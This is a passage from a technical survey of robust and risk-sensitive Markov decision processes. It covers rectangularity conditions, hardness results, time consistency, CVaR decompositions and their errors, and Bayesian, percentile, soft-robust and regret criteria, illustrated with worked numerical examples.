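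1. Each vertex becomes a state with only one action, so there is only one policy to evaluate.
2. The uncertainty set contains every kernel that moves only along the arrows and in which the probabilities entering each state also add up to 1.
3. The process starts at a chosen vertex, which pays 1 on every visit. All other vertices pay nothing.

The adversary lowers the return by keeping the process away from the start for as long as possible. The condition on incoming probabilities makes the process spend equal time, in the long run, in all the states it keeps visiting, so the average time between visits to the start is at most $n$ steps. Because $\gamma^t$ is convex in $t$, the return is lowest, at $1/(1-\gamma^n)$, when every gap is exactly $n$ steps. The adversary can achieve this only if the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. With four vertices and $\gamma=0.9$, the threshold $1/(1-\gamma^n)$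 is 2.91. If the only arrows join the vertices into two separate pairs, the process returns to the start every second step and the worst-case value is 5.26.

Computing the worst-case value is therefore enough to decide whether the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle. The problem is hard even though the uncertainty set is a convex polytope, because the condition on incoming probabilities links the states to each other. Without that condition, the set would be s-rectangular and the adversary's problem would be an ordinary MDP.

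Even for rectangular sets, exact solutions can be hard to compute. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied the problem of deciding whether some policy has a robust value above a given threshold when the sets are described by linear inequalities. For sa-rectangular sets, they prove that evaluating a fixed policy takes polynomial time and that the threshold problem is in NP. Robust policy iteration also takes polynomial time if the discount factor is fixed. For s-rectangular sets, they show only that the threshold problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory but perhaps exponential time. A polynomial-time algorithm for the threshold problem would also solve parity games, which are two-player games on graphs with no known polynomial-time algorithm. For ordinary MDPs, linear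 programming solves the threshold problem in polynomial time.

### Why s-rectangularity is necessary

A simplified version of another example from Grand-Clément shows what goes wrong when two states share a parameter. The process lasts one step and starts in state A or state B. The adversary chooses a single $p$ between 0 and 1 that applies in both states. State A gives a reward of $1-p$. In state B, the planner can decline a bet and get 0, or accept it and get $2p-1$ on average.

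If the process is certain to start in B, the planner should decline, since the adversary would set $p=0$ and the bet would lose 1. If A and B are equally likely, the planner should accept the bet half the time. Its expected return is then

$$\frac12(1-p)+\frac12\cdot\frac12(2p-1)=\frac14$$

for every $p$, whereas always declining guarantees only 0. The bet works as insurance, because it pays when $p$ is high and state A pays little. The insurance is worth having only if the process might have started in A, so no policy is best for both starting distributions. Solving each state separately gives a worst case of 0 in A and 0 in B, and misses the guaranteed 0.25 altogether.

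A policy is uniformly optimal if it is optimal for every starting distribution. Grand-Clément proves that, with at least two states and two actions, a closed convex uncertainty set has a uniformly optimal policy for every reward function and discount factor only if the set is s-rectangular. This remains true when policies can depend on the past. If the uniformly optimal policy must also be deterministic, the set must be sa-rectangular. By a similar theorem, the robust Bellman equation for a closed convex set gives the correct robust value for all rewards, discount factors and starting distributions only if the set is s-rectangular.

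These theorems assume that a method must work for every reward function, including rewards that depend on the next state. A planner usually has only one reward function, so a non-rectangular set may be manageable in a particular problem.

### Shared factors

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link the states through a small number $r$ of common factors. Each factor $w_i$ is a probability distribution over next states, and every row of the kernel is a weighted average of them:

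$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}u^i_{s,a}\,w_i(s').$$

In a medical model, for instance, each factor might describe how patients with a typical condition progress. An error in one factor would then affect every state in which that factor has nonzero weight.

The set is r-rectangular if the adversary picks each factor independently from its own set $\mathcal{W}_i$. This relaxes the requirement that transitions in different states vary separately, but the planner has to know the weights $u^i_{s,a}$ exactly. The factors must also be independent, because otherwise the factor model can represent any uncertainty set and the problem is again computationally hard. For r-rectangular sets, Goyal and Grand-Clement give an efficient algorithm and prove that some deterministic policy is optimal. Every sa-rectangular set is r-rectangular, but some s-rectangular sets are not.

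In their experiments, the policy for the factor set had better worst-case and nominal returns than the policy for an s-rectangular set. However, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) found in *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* that the link between states does not itself make the planner less cautious. When rewards don't depend on the next state, as the efficient algorithm assumes, every policy has the same worst-case value over the factor set as over the smallest s-rectangular set that contains it.

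This is because the adversary wants each factor to lead to low-value states. The factor that minimizes $\sum_{s'}w_i(s')V(s')$ is the same in every state, so the adversary gains nothing from being free to choose a different one in each. The advantage in the experiments must therefore come from comparing the factor set with some other s-rectangular set, not with its own rectangular extension. A factor model can still help a designer choose a smaller set.

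### Limits on how much can go wrong

"Lightning does not strike twice" sets restrain the adversary in another way, by limiting how often the environment may depart from the nominal model. Suppose a delivery route crosses ten bridges, and each closed bridge causes an hour's delay. A rectangular adversary that can close any bridge closes all ten and causes ten hours of delay, whereas an adversary limited to two closures can cause only two hours.

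In return, the planner needs more memory. The danger ahead depends on how many departures have already happened, so a policy based only on the current state is no longer enough. If the planner can observe the departures, it can add their count to the state and solve the larger problem by working backwards from the end. With at most $k$ departures, the larger problem has up to $k+1$ copies of each original state. This is consistent with the necessity theorems because the adversary's options depend only on the enlarged state.

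The general form of this idea is $k$-rectangularity. The adversary's past choices may restrict its remaining choices, but only to one of at most $k$ possible sets, and the planner can track which one applies. An s-rectangular set is the case $k=1$. Goyal and Grand-Clément credit Shie Mannor and colleagues with showing in 2016 that $k$-rectangular problems can be solved efficiently. Grand-Clément and colleagues note that the model assumes a finite horizon.

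A designer may instead want to limit the total size of the error. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, put a single ball around the whole kernel,

$$\|P-\hat P\|_p\le\beta,$$

so that a large error in one state leaves less room for errors elsewhere. They argue that rectangular sets are too cautious because most of their volume lies near the corners, where every state has a large error at once. In ten dimensions, for example, a ball fills only 0.25% of the cube around it. But volume is a poor guide to caution. A factor set can have no volume at all within its rectangular extension and still have the same worst-case value.

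Kumar and colleagues' main step is to write the ball as a union of sa-rectangular sets, one for each way of dividing the budget $\beta$ among states and actions. Let $b_{s,a}$ be the share of each state and action, and let $k$ be a direction of change of length at most 1 whose entries add up to zero. The robust value of a fixed policy is then

$$R(\pi,\hat P)-\gamma\max_{b,k}\frac{\big(\sum_s d^\pi(s)\,b^\pi(s)\big)\big(\sum_s k(s)\,V^\pi(s)\big)}{1+\gamma\sum_s k(s)\,B^\pi(s)}.$$

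Here $V^\pi$ is the policy's value function under the nominal model, $d^\pi$ is its discounted number of visits to each state, and $b^\pi$ is the average of $b$ over the policy's actions. The numerator is large when the adversary uses its budget on states the policy visits often and moves probability away from high-value states. The denominator, in which $B^\pi$ is the value function with $b$ as the reward, accounts for how the changed kernel alters later visits. Every quantity except $b$ and $k$ comes from the nominal model.

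The formula holds only if $\beta$ is small enough that no probability in the ball becomes negative. If the nominal model gives any transition zero probability, no positive radius qualifies unless the designer excludes that transition from the ball. Kumar and colleagues report that their evaluation method clearly outperforms brute-force search. They note that the usual NP-hardness proof relies on sets with many linear constraints, whereas a ball has only one constraint on its size. The proof therefore doesn't apply to balls, but this doesn't establish that a polynomial-time algorithm exists, and they describe these problems only as "potentially tractable". They use policy gradient methods to find a good policy.

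### Policy gradient methods

A policy gradient method improves a policy through many small changes. For a robust MDP, it finds the worst kernel for the current policy, adjusts the action probabilities in the direction that most improves the return under that kernel, and repeats. This does not require a robust Bellman equation, so it seems to avoid the need for rectangularity. It requires only a way to find the worst kernel, which is easy if the uncertainty set contains only a few kernels. Several papers claimed that this procedure finds a nearly optimal policy for any closed uncertainty set if every state has some chance of being the starting state.

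*Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) showed that the claim, which an earlier paper led by Kitamura had also made, is false. The counterexample has three states, two actions and two possible kernels, with a discount factor of 0.9. One state is costly, and the aim is to minimize the worst-case cost. Always taking the first action costs 0.1, and always taking the second costs 0.505. Yet any small change to the second policy raises its worst-case cost, so the method gets stuck there. With a small enough step size $\eta$, no action probability ever moves more than $3\eta$ from its starting value.

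Kitamura and colleagues prove that finding even a nearly optimal stationary policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a finite list of kernels, so a better search method would not solve the problem in general. The planner can easily evaluate a given policy by trying each kernel in turn, and the hard part is searching for the policy. The Hamiltonian-cycle problem, by contrast, has only one policy, and the hard part is finding the worst kernel.

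The guarantee does hold if every policy has a unique worst-case kernel, as in ordinary MDPs and in problems where only the costs are uncertain. It also holds if every policy has a robust action-value function, which is true of sa-rectangular and r-rectangular sets. Robust value iteration can solve s-rectangular problems, but Kitamura and colleagues list as an open problem whether policy gradient methods can get stuck on them too.

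## Time consistency and the link with risk measures

A plan is time consistent if the planner judges it best at the start and still judges it best when carrying out the later steps. Planners that maximize expected return under a single model make time-consistent plans, because Bayesian updating never gives them a reason to change course. A worst-case planner, however, may choose a plan, learn something it always knew it might learn, and then prefer to do something else.

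### An urn that reverses a plan

One third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and the planner can bet on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". A winning bet pays 1. The person who drew the ball then announces whether it is yellow, and the planner may switch bets before seeing it.

Let $b$ be the share of black balls, which lies between 0 and 2/3. The bet on "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 whatever $b$ is. The bet on "red or yellow" wins with probability $1-b$, which can be as low as 1/3. A worst-case planner therefore initially chooses "black or yellow".

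Suppose the announcement is "not yellow". The planner updates the uncertainty set prior by prior, as is usual, applying Bayes' rule to each model and keeping all the results. The probability of black becomes $b/(1/3+b)$, which ranges from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" now guarantees 0 and "red or yellow" guarantees 1/3, so the planner switches to the latter.

The planner could have foreseen this. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, the planner will prefer "red or yellow". At the start, however, it prefers "black or yellow", because an urn with few black balls has many yellow ones, and the yellow balls make up for the shortage of black. They no longer do so after the announcement that the ball isn't yellow. A planner that can commit to its first choice keeps the guarantee of 2/3, while one that replans ends up with a strategy that guaranteed only 1/3 at the start.

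In 2003, the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed to remedy this by enlarging the uncertainty set until it is rectangular. In the urn example, the enlarged set combines any possible probability of yellow, $y$, with any possible updated probability of black, $q$, even if the two come from different compositions of the urn. Both range from 0 to 2/3. "Black or yellow" then wins with probability $y+(1-y)q$, which is 0 when $y=q=0$. "Red or yellow" wins with probability $y+(1-y)(1-q)$, which is never below 1/3.

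| Bet | Guarantee at the start | Guarantee after "not yellow" | Guarantee at the start, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The planner now prefers "red or yellow" throughout, but it has given up a guarantee of 2/3 that it knew to be correct. The enlarged set allows any share of red from 1/9 to 1, although the planner knows the share is 1/3. The planner can recover part of the loss by tossing a fair coin between the two bets after hearing "not yellow". If the adversary can't see the toss, the planner is guaranteed 1/2 under the enlarged set.

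Another option is to change the update instead of the set. The infra-Bayesian update, covered in a later section, keeps track of the payoff each model predicted in the branches that didn't happen, such as the win on yellow.

### One unknown kernel or a new one at every step

Enlarging the set amounts to letting the adversary choose again. In the urn example, it can use one composition to set the probability that the ball is yellow and another to set the probability that a ball that isn't yellow is black.

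Li and Shapiro (2025), in *Rectangularity and duality of distributionally robust Markov decision processes*, distinguish static and game formulations of such problems. In the static formulation used so far, the adversary picks one kernel at the start and keeps it, while in the game formulation it picks again at every step. The game adversary can always repeat its first choice, so the planner's guarantee is never higher in the game than in the static problem.

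How much lower the game's value is depends on what the adversary sees before choosing. Grand-Clément proves that if the adversary sees the current state and action, the game has the same value as the static problem over the smallest sa-rectangular set containing the original one. If it sees only the state, the same holds for the smallest s-rectangular set, provided that set is convex. The static problem and the corresponding game therefore have equal values when the original set is sa-rectangular, or s-rectangular and convex. The 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui established this kind of equality for rectangular sets. It holds because, once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary discounted MDP, which always has an optimal rule that does not change over time. With a finite horizon, the worst kernel may depend on how many steps remain.

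The two values can differ when the set is s-rectangular but not convex. In the earlier example with two possible kernels, a policy that learned which kernel was in force guaranteed 4.29 at $\gamma=0.9$. If the adversary can switch kernels at every step, past observations are useless, and the best guarantee falls to 2.37.

Grand-Clément also gives an example with a convex uncertainty set that isn't rectangular. A process has two states, and the planner earns 1 whenever the process stays in its current state. One kernel sends both states to the first state, the other sends both to the second, and the uncertainty set contains all mixtures of the two. An adversary that alternates between the two kernels makes the process move at every step, so the return is 0. If the adversary must use the same mixture at every step, the process sometimes stays put, and at $\gamma=0.9$ the worst-case return is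 about 4.99.

The right formulation depends on the environment. Wind may change between steps, but the friction of a warehouse floor is unknown but mostly fixed. For the floor, the game guards against changes that won't happen, although it gives the robot a plan it will have no reason to abandon.

### Consistency without rectangularity

Rectangularity is sufficient for time consistency but not always necessary. *Time (in)consistency of multistage distributionally robust inventory models with moment constraints* (Xin and Goldberg, 2013) studies a seller who orders stock each period before knowing the demand, and pays for both leftovers and shortages. The seller knows only the range, mean and variance of demand in each period, and demand is independent across periods. In the static version, the seller can't recompute the policy later. In the dynamic programming version, the seller solves a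 new worst-case problem after each period.

They call the problem weakly time consistent if some policy is optimal in both the static and dynamic versions, and strongly time consistent if every policy that is optimal in the static version is also optimal in the dynamic one. Depending on the numbers, the problem can have neither property, or only the weak one. It can also be strongly consistent even when the optimal policy has different values in the two versions, so a gap between the values doesn't prove that the seller will want to change policy.

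Xin and Goldberg contrast this with a 2012 result by Alexander Shapiro. If the seller knows only the mean and range of demand, the problem is always weakly time consistent and the two values are equal. Because costs are convex in demand, the expected cost for a given mean is highest when demand is always at one end of its range or the other. That distribution is the worst at every stock level, so the adversary gains nothing by waiting to see the stock level. If the variance is also fixed, the worst distribution can depend on the stock level, and waiting can help.

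This doesn't contradict the necessity theorems in the previous section, which cover all reward functions at once and not one seller's costs.

### Risk measures as worst cases

So far the planner has been neutral toward risk. A risk-averse planner dislikes bad outcomes even when it knows all the probabilities. It ranks uncertain returns by a risk measure $\psi$, which assigns a single number to each random return, with higher numbers better here. A risk measure is coherent if it satisfies four conditions:

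- If $X$ is at least as high as $Y$ in every outcome, then $\psi(X)\ge\psi(Y)$.
- Adding a certain amount $c$ to the return adds $c$ to the measure.
- Multiplying the return by a positive number multiplies the measure by the same number.
- $\psi(X+Y)\ge\psi(X)+\psi(Y)$, so combining two returns never looks worse than holding them separately.

When there are finitely many outcomes, a risk measure is coherent exactly when

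$$\psi(Z)=\min_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}\mathbb{E}_q[Z]$$

for some closed set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions. Any such minimum clearly satisfies the four conditions. In the other direction, the last two conditions make $\psi$ concave, and a concave function that scales in this way is a minimum of linear functions. The first condition makes the weights in those linear functions nonnegative, and the second makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities. Every uncertainty set therefore defines a coherent risk measure, and every coherent risk measure has an uncertainty set.

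The best-known example in reinforcement learning is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At level $\alpha$, it is the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, give two equivalent definitions. With $p$ the known distribution and $(x)_+$ equal to $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, they are

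$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z)=\max_{z}\Big\{z-\frac{1}{\alpha}\mathbb{E}\big[(z-Z)_+\big]\Big\}=\min_{q\le p/\alpha}\mathbb{E}_q[Z].$$

The second form is the worst-case expectation when an adversary may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, the adversary cannot change the probabilities, so CVaR equals the mean. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible outcome.

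Suppose the driver in the two-route example knows that the new route succeeds with probability exactly 0.7. At $\alpha=0.5$, the adversary can double the probability of failure from 0.3 to 0.6, so the new route has a CVaR of 0.4 and the driver takes the known route, worth 0.6. A risk-neutral but ambiguity-averse driver who thinks the success probability could be anything from 0.4 to 1 also values the new route at 0.4 and makes the same choice. We can't tell from the choice whether a driver is averse to risk or to ambiguity.

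The Kullback–Leibler sets from earlier sections also correspond to a risk measure, entropic value at risk. Its uncertainty set at level $\alpha$ has radius $-\log\alpha$, so a radius of 0.032 corresponds to a level of about 0.97.

### Nested risk and the risk of the total return

In a sequential problem, the planner can apply a risk measure at every step or once to the total return. A nested risk measure does the former:

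$$V(s)=\max_a\;\psi_{s,a}\big(r(s,a)+\gamma V(s')\big),$$

where $\psi_{s,a}$ measures the risk in the next state $s'$. If each $\psi_{s,a}$ is coherent, we can replace it by a minimum over distributions, which gives the robust Bellman equation for an sa-rectangular set. Robust value iteration then solves the problem, and the resulting plan is time consistent. *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021) likewise writes the nested problem as a game in which an opponent chooses a distribution at every stage.

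Nested measures can be extremely cautious. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin ten times and earns 1 for each head. With CVaR at $\alpha=0.5$ applied at every toss, the adversary can double the probability of tails to 1 each time, so the nested value is 0. A fair coin gives this return, ten tails in a row, with a probability of only 1 in 1,024. The CVaR of the total at the same level is about 3.8, and the mean is 5.

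A static risk measure applies once, to the total return. It is less cautious, but it can lead to the same kind of reversal as in the urn example. In an example adapted from Hau and colleagues, a process starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, the planner can take 0 for certain or a gamble that yields 100 with probability 0.6 and −50 with probability 0.4. State B yields 100 for certain.

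At $\alpha=0.5$, the planner intends to gamble if it reaches A, because the worst half of all outcomes then averages 40 (−50 with probability 0.2 and 100 with probability 0.3), compared with 0 if it declines. Once the process is in A, however, the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages −20, so a planner that recomputes its CVaR there declines. The best action in A depends on what the planner would have received in B, so a Bellman equation on the original states can't be used to find it. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) likewise notes that CVaR is easy to compute for single decisions but that dynamic programming fails for sequential ones.

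### A Bellman equation for CVaR and its correction

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) interprets the CVaR of the total return as protection against a limited amount of model error. An adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by factors whose product along any path can't exceed $1/\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.5$, it can double one probability along a path, or raise two by 41% each. In the nested version, it could double a probability at every step. In general, the worst-case expected return equals the CVaR only if the adversary's factors at each step can depend on the whole path so far, because that path affects whether the total return will be among the worst.

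They then proposed a Bellman equation that adds the current risk level $y$ to the state. In terms of rewards it is

$$V(s,y)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{\xi}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\big(s',\,y\,\xi(s')\big)\Big],$$

where the factors $\xi(s')$ lie between 0 and $1/y$ and keep the total probability at 1. If the adversary makes a state more likely, it uses up some of its budget, and the risk level there rises toward 1. Chow and colleagues claimed that the solution gives the best achievable CVaR for every starting state and every risk level at once. Many later papers built on the method, including work on planning the motion of automated vehicles.

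Hau and colleagues showed that the claim is false. Their counterexample is the process above, with state B paying 10 instead of 100. At $\alpha=0.5$, the CVaR is 0 for declining the gamble and −14 for accepting it. Randomizing can't help, because the CVaR of a mixture of policies is never higher than the average of their CVaRs. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the Bellman equation gives 4.

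The error comes from the order of moves. Let $w$ be the probability the adversary assigns to state A, which in this example is also the risk level in A. The Bellman equation lets the planner choose its action after seeing $w$, but a real policy has to choose one action in A without knowing $w$. The worst case for declining is $w=1$, which gives 0, and the worst case for gambling is $w=0.4$, which gives −14. A planner that sees $w$ avoids both, because it would gamble at $w=1$, for a value of 40, and decline at $w=0.4$, for a value of 6. The adversary then does best with $w=0.6$, where both actions give 4. Because the actions are tied there, the algorithm might even return the gamble.

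A finer grid of risk levels doesn't fix this. The decomposition is correct for evaluating a fixed policy whose actions don't depend on the risk level, and Hau and colleagues suggest that this is why the error went unnoticed. They also found that a similar decomposition for entropic value at risk fails even when the policy is fixed. A decomposition for value at risk, which is a quantile of the return, does work for finding the best policy, because its formula maximizes over risk levels instead of minimizing, and the order of two maximizations doesn't matter.

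The same fact gives a correct method for CVaR. The first definition above is a maximum over a target $z$, so the planner can fix $z$, find the policy with the smallest expected shortfall below it, and then search for the best $z$. For each target this is an ordinary MDP, provided the state includes the reward accumulated so far. That adds a continuous variable, which takes a lot of computation to handle, and the answer applies to only one risk level.

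Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the value the 2015 method assigns to a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is. They also found an MDP in which no deterministic policy based only on the state and the running risk level is optimal for every initial risk level. Planners that start at levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a running level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there. Since no single such policy suits all three, they recommend training a separate policy for each risk level of interest.

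## Bayesian, percentile, soft-robust and regret criteria

A policy's expected return depends on the transition kernel, so a planner that is unsure of the kernel has a range of possible expected returns for each policy. A robust planner judges the policy by the lowest value in that range. A planner with a posterior over kernels has other options, including applying the risk measures of the previous section to that posterior. CVaR, which the previous section used to measure the risk of bad luck in a known environment, then measures the risk of being in a bad environment.

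*Decision Making and Reinforcement Learning under Parameter Uncertainty* (Mannor, 2007) describes a clothing retailer deciding which customers to send a catalog. With 1.7 million customers, luck with individual buyers largely averages out, but an error in the model affects them all. The estimated average value of a customer still had a standard deviation of $2 across 250 subsamples of 657,000 observations each. Such a retailer has reason to be ambiguity-averse even if it is risk-neutral.

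### Five ways to judge a policy

Let $b$ be the posterior over kernels, and let $R(\pi,P)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, as before. A Bayesian planner maximizes the posterior mean,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[R(\pi,P)\big],$$

and is therefore neutral toward ambiguity.

A planner using the percentile criterion looks for the highest return $y$ that some policy reaches with posterior probability at least $1-\epsilon$:

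$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\; y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{P\sim b}\big(R(\pi,P)\ge y\big)\ge 1-\epsilon .$$

At $\epsilon=0.1$, this is the 10th percentile of the policy's expected returns across models.

*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, 2020) objects that a percentile ignores how bad the returns below it are. Suppose two policies both return 0.6 under 91% of models. Under the other 9%, the first returns 0.5 and the second returns −100. Both have a 10th percentile of 0.6. Posterior CVaR, written $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(\pi,P)\big)$ with $P\sim b$, averages the return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of models. At $\alpha=0.1$, it is 0.51 for the first policy and about −90 for the second.

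Lobo and colleagues' other complaint is that the percentile takes no account of average performance. Their soft-robust criterion mixes the mean with the CVaR:

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[R(\pi,P)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big(R(\pi,P)\big),\qquad 0\le\lambda\le1 .$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes a mix of the mean and the worst case. Other researchers use "soft-robust" differently. *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (Derman, Mann and colleagues, 2018) uses it for a plain average over a distribution on the uncertainty set. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) counts an uncertainty penalty on the reward as soft robustness. Below, the term means the mix of mean and CVaR.

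Minimax regret requires an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ but no posterior. The regret of a policy under a kernel is the difference between the best return anyone could get under that kernel and the return of the policy. The planner makes the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_\pi\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\Big[\max_{\pi'}R(\pi',P)-R(\pi,P)\Big].$$

### Choosing between the two routes

In the two-route example, the known route is worth 0.6 and the new one has succeeded on 7 of 10 attempts. With a uniform prior, the posterior density of the new route's success rate $p$ is proportional to $p^7(1-p)^3$. The table uses this posterior for the first four criteria. For the last two, it uses the interval from 0.5 to 0.9, which holds 87% of the posterior probability.

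| Criterion | New route | Known route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.667 | 0.6 | New |
| 10th percentile | 0.49 | 0.6 | Known |
| Posterior CVaR, worst 10% | 0.42 | 0.6 | Known |
| Soft-robust, $\lambda=0.5$, worst 10% | 0.54 | 0.6 | Known |
| Worst case | 0.5 | 0.6 | Known |
| Largest regret (lower is better) | 0.1 | 0.3 | New |

The choice depends on the parameters as well as the criterion. There is about a 30% chance that the new route's success rate is below 0.6, so a driver using the percentile criterion would take it if $\epsilon$ were above 0.30. A driver using the soft-robust criterion would take it if $\lambda$ were below about 0.27.

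The last two rows use the same interval but lead to opposite choices. A driver does 0.1 worse on the new route than on the known one if $p$ is 0.5, but 0.3 better if $p$ is 0.9. A worst-case planner considers only the first possibility, while a regret planner compares the two. If the driver can randomize, taking the new route 75% of the time lowers the largest regret to 0.075.

Under minimax regret, adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose there is also a ferry, worth 0.9 if $p=0.5$ and falling steadily to 0 if $p=0.9$. The new route's largest regret rises to 0.4, because at $p=0.5$ the driver could have taken the ferry. The known route's largest regret is still 0.3, and the ferry's is 0.9. A driver who has to pick one route now switches from the new route to the known one. This can't happen under the other criteria in the table, because a route's value under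 them doesn't depend on which other routes are available.

### Making the posterior part of the state

In a sequential problem, the average return across models differs from the return under the average model. The machine from earlier sections earns 1 per step until it breaks. With a uniform prior and 50 steps without a breakdown, its average survival probability per step is 51/52, or about 0.98. At $\gamma=0.99$, a machine with exactly that probability has an expected return of 34, but the average over the posterior is 47 because some plausible machines hardly ever break. Planning with the average model would be correct if the environment drew a new model at every step.

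If the kernel is fixed but unknown, the agent can learn about it while acting. A Bayes-adaptive MDP takes this into account by adding the posterior to the state. Its Bellman equation is

$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\bar P_b(s'\mid s,a)\,V\big(s',b'\big)\Big],$$

where $\bar P_b$ is the average kernel under the current posterior and $b'$ is the posterior after the agent has seen action $a$ lead from $s$ to $s'$. An action is now valuable partly because of what the agent learns from it. The equation needs no separate exploration bonus, since better information leads to better choices later and so already raises $V(s',b')$.

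Suppose the driver discovers a third route with no record at all. Under a uniform prior its expected success rate is 0.5, so for a single trip the known route is better. With ten trips to make, the driver could try the third route once, keep using it if the trip succeeds, and go back to the known route otherwise. A success raises the expected rate to 2/3. The expected total is

$$0.5+9\left(\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot 0.6\right)=6.2,$$

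compared with 6 for staying on the known route. The optimal policy does a little better, because it can also abandon the third route after later failures. Without discounting, the experiment first becomes worthwhile at four trips, with an expected total of 2.43 instead of 2.40.

The size of the enlarged state makes exact solutions infeasible in all but the simplest problems. With 10 states and 3 actions, a kernel has 270 free probabilities, and the posterior has to describe uncertainty about all of them.

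### When the best policy needs a memory

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to agents that train in some situations and then have to act in new ones. In its example, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. With enough training, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so using the map is optimal in all of them. But if it misreads more than 5% of the maps in new zoos, it would do better there by looking through the windows.

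The map contains all the information the robot needs, so the problem is an ordinary MDP, but the robot doesn't know how to read an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues model this uncertainty as a partially observable MDP (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. In their "epistemic POMDP", each episode begins by drawing one MDP from the posterior, and the hidden part of the state is which MDP was drawn. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return in this POMDP equals its expected return in new situations. The epistemic POMDP is another way of describing a Bayes-adaptive MDP.

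The agent learns about the hidden MDP during an episode, so the best policy generally depends on the history. Ghosh and colleagues tested this with an image-labeling game in which the agent guesses until it is right or 20 steps have passed, losing a point for each wrong guess. They trained a standard deep Q-learning agent on 10,000 images of clothing. On new images, it either guessed correctly at once or repeated the same wrong guess until the episode ended. Agents that switched to random guesses after an error, or tried the labels from most to least likely, did as well as the Q-learning agent in training and better on new images.

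Suppose two labels remain plausible, with posterior probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that always guesses the first is wrong 20 times with probability 0.2, for an average of 4 errors. An agent that remembers its first guess can switch if it was wrong, so it makes 0.2 errors on average. The best policy without memory guesses each label with probability proportional to the square root of its posterior probability, here 2/3 and 1/3, and makes 0.8 errors on average. In an ordinary MDP, neither memory nor randomization would help.

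Two more examples from Ghosh and colleagues show that an optimal policy for one model can be far from the best policy under uncertainty. In the first, an action earns a reward of 1 per step in one model and $-c$ per step in another, and doing nothing earns 0. If the second model has probability 1% and $c=200$, always taking the action is optimal with probability 99%, but its expected reward is $-1.01$ per step. Choosing between the two options with equal probability has an expected reward of $-0.505$ per step.

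In the second example, two models are equally likely, and each of two risky actions gives a reward of 1 in one model and −2 in the other. The best policy without memory is to do nothing, although this is suboptimal in both models. An agent that can remember its rewards should try one of the risky actions. Its expected reward on the first step is −0.5, but the outcome shows which action gives 1, and the agent can take that action from then on. At $\gamma=0.9$, the expected discounted return is 8.5.

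Ghosh and colleagues also proposed LEEP, a practical approximation that they call "crude". It trains several policies on overlapping samples of the training situations and penalizes disagreement between them. The combined policy then chooses each action with probability proportional to the highest probability any of the policies assigns to it. They tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen video games, using 200 training levels per game. On new levels, it did clearly better than a standard algorithm in three games and about equally well in the fourth. The combined policy has no memory, so it can't learn within an episode and hedges by randomizing instead.

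### What planners can compute

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that some forms of the percentile problem can be solved efficiently and that others are "highly intractable". The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports their results in more detail. The problem is NP-hard in general, even if only the rewards are uncertain. The important exception is when the kernel is known and the uncertainty about the rewards is normally distributed.

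To see why, let $x(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times a policy is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's expected return is $\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in the rewards. If the vector of rewards has mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Theta$, the return is normally distributed with mean $\mu^\top x$ and variance $x^\top\Theta x$. Its $\epsilon$ percentile is therefore

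$$\mu^\top x-z_\epsilon\sqrt{x^\top\Theta x},$$

where $z_\epsilon$ is about 1.28 at $\epsilon=0.1$. For a known kernel, linear constraints describe all the visit counts that a policy can produce. The percentile is a concave function of $x$ when $\epsilon$ is at most 1/2, so the planner can maximize it as a second-order cone program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle efficiently. The penalty resembles the one for a Euclidean ball of rewards in the section on robust MDPs, but here a single term covers all the states together.

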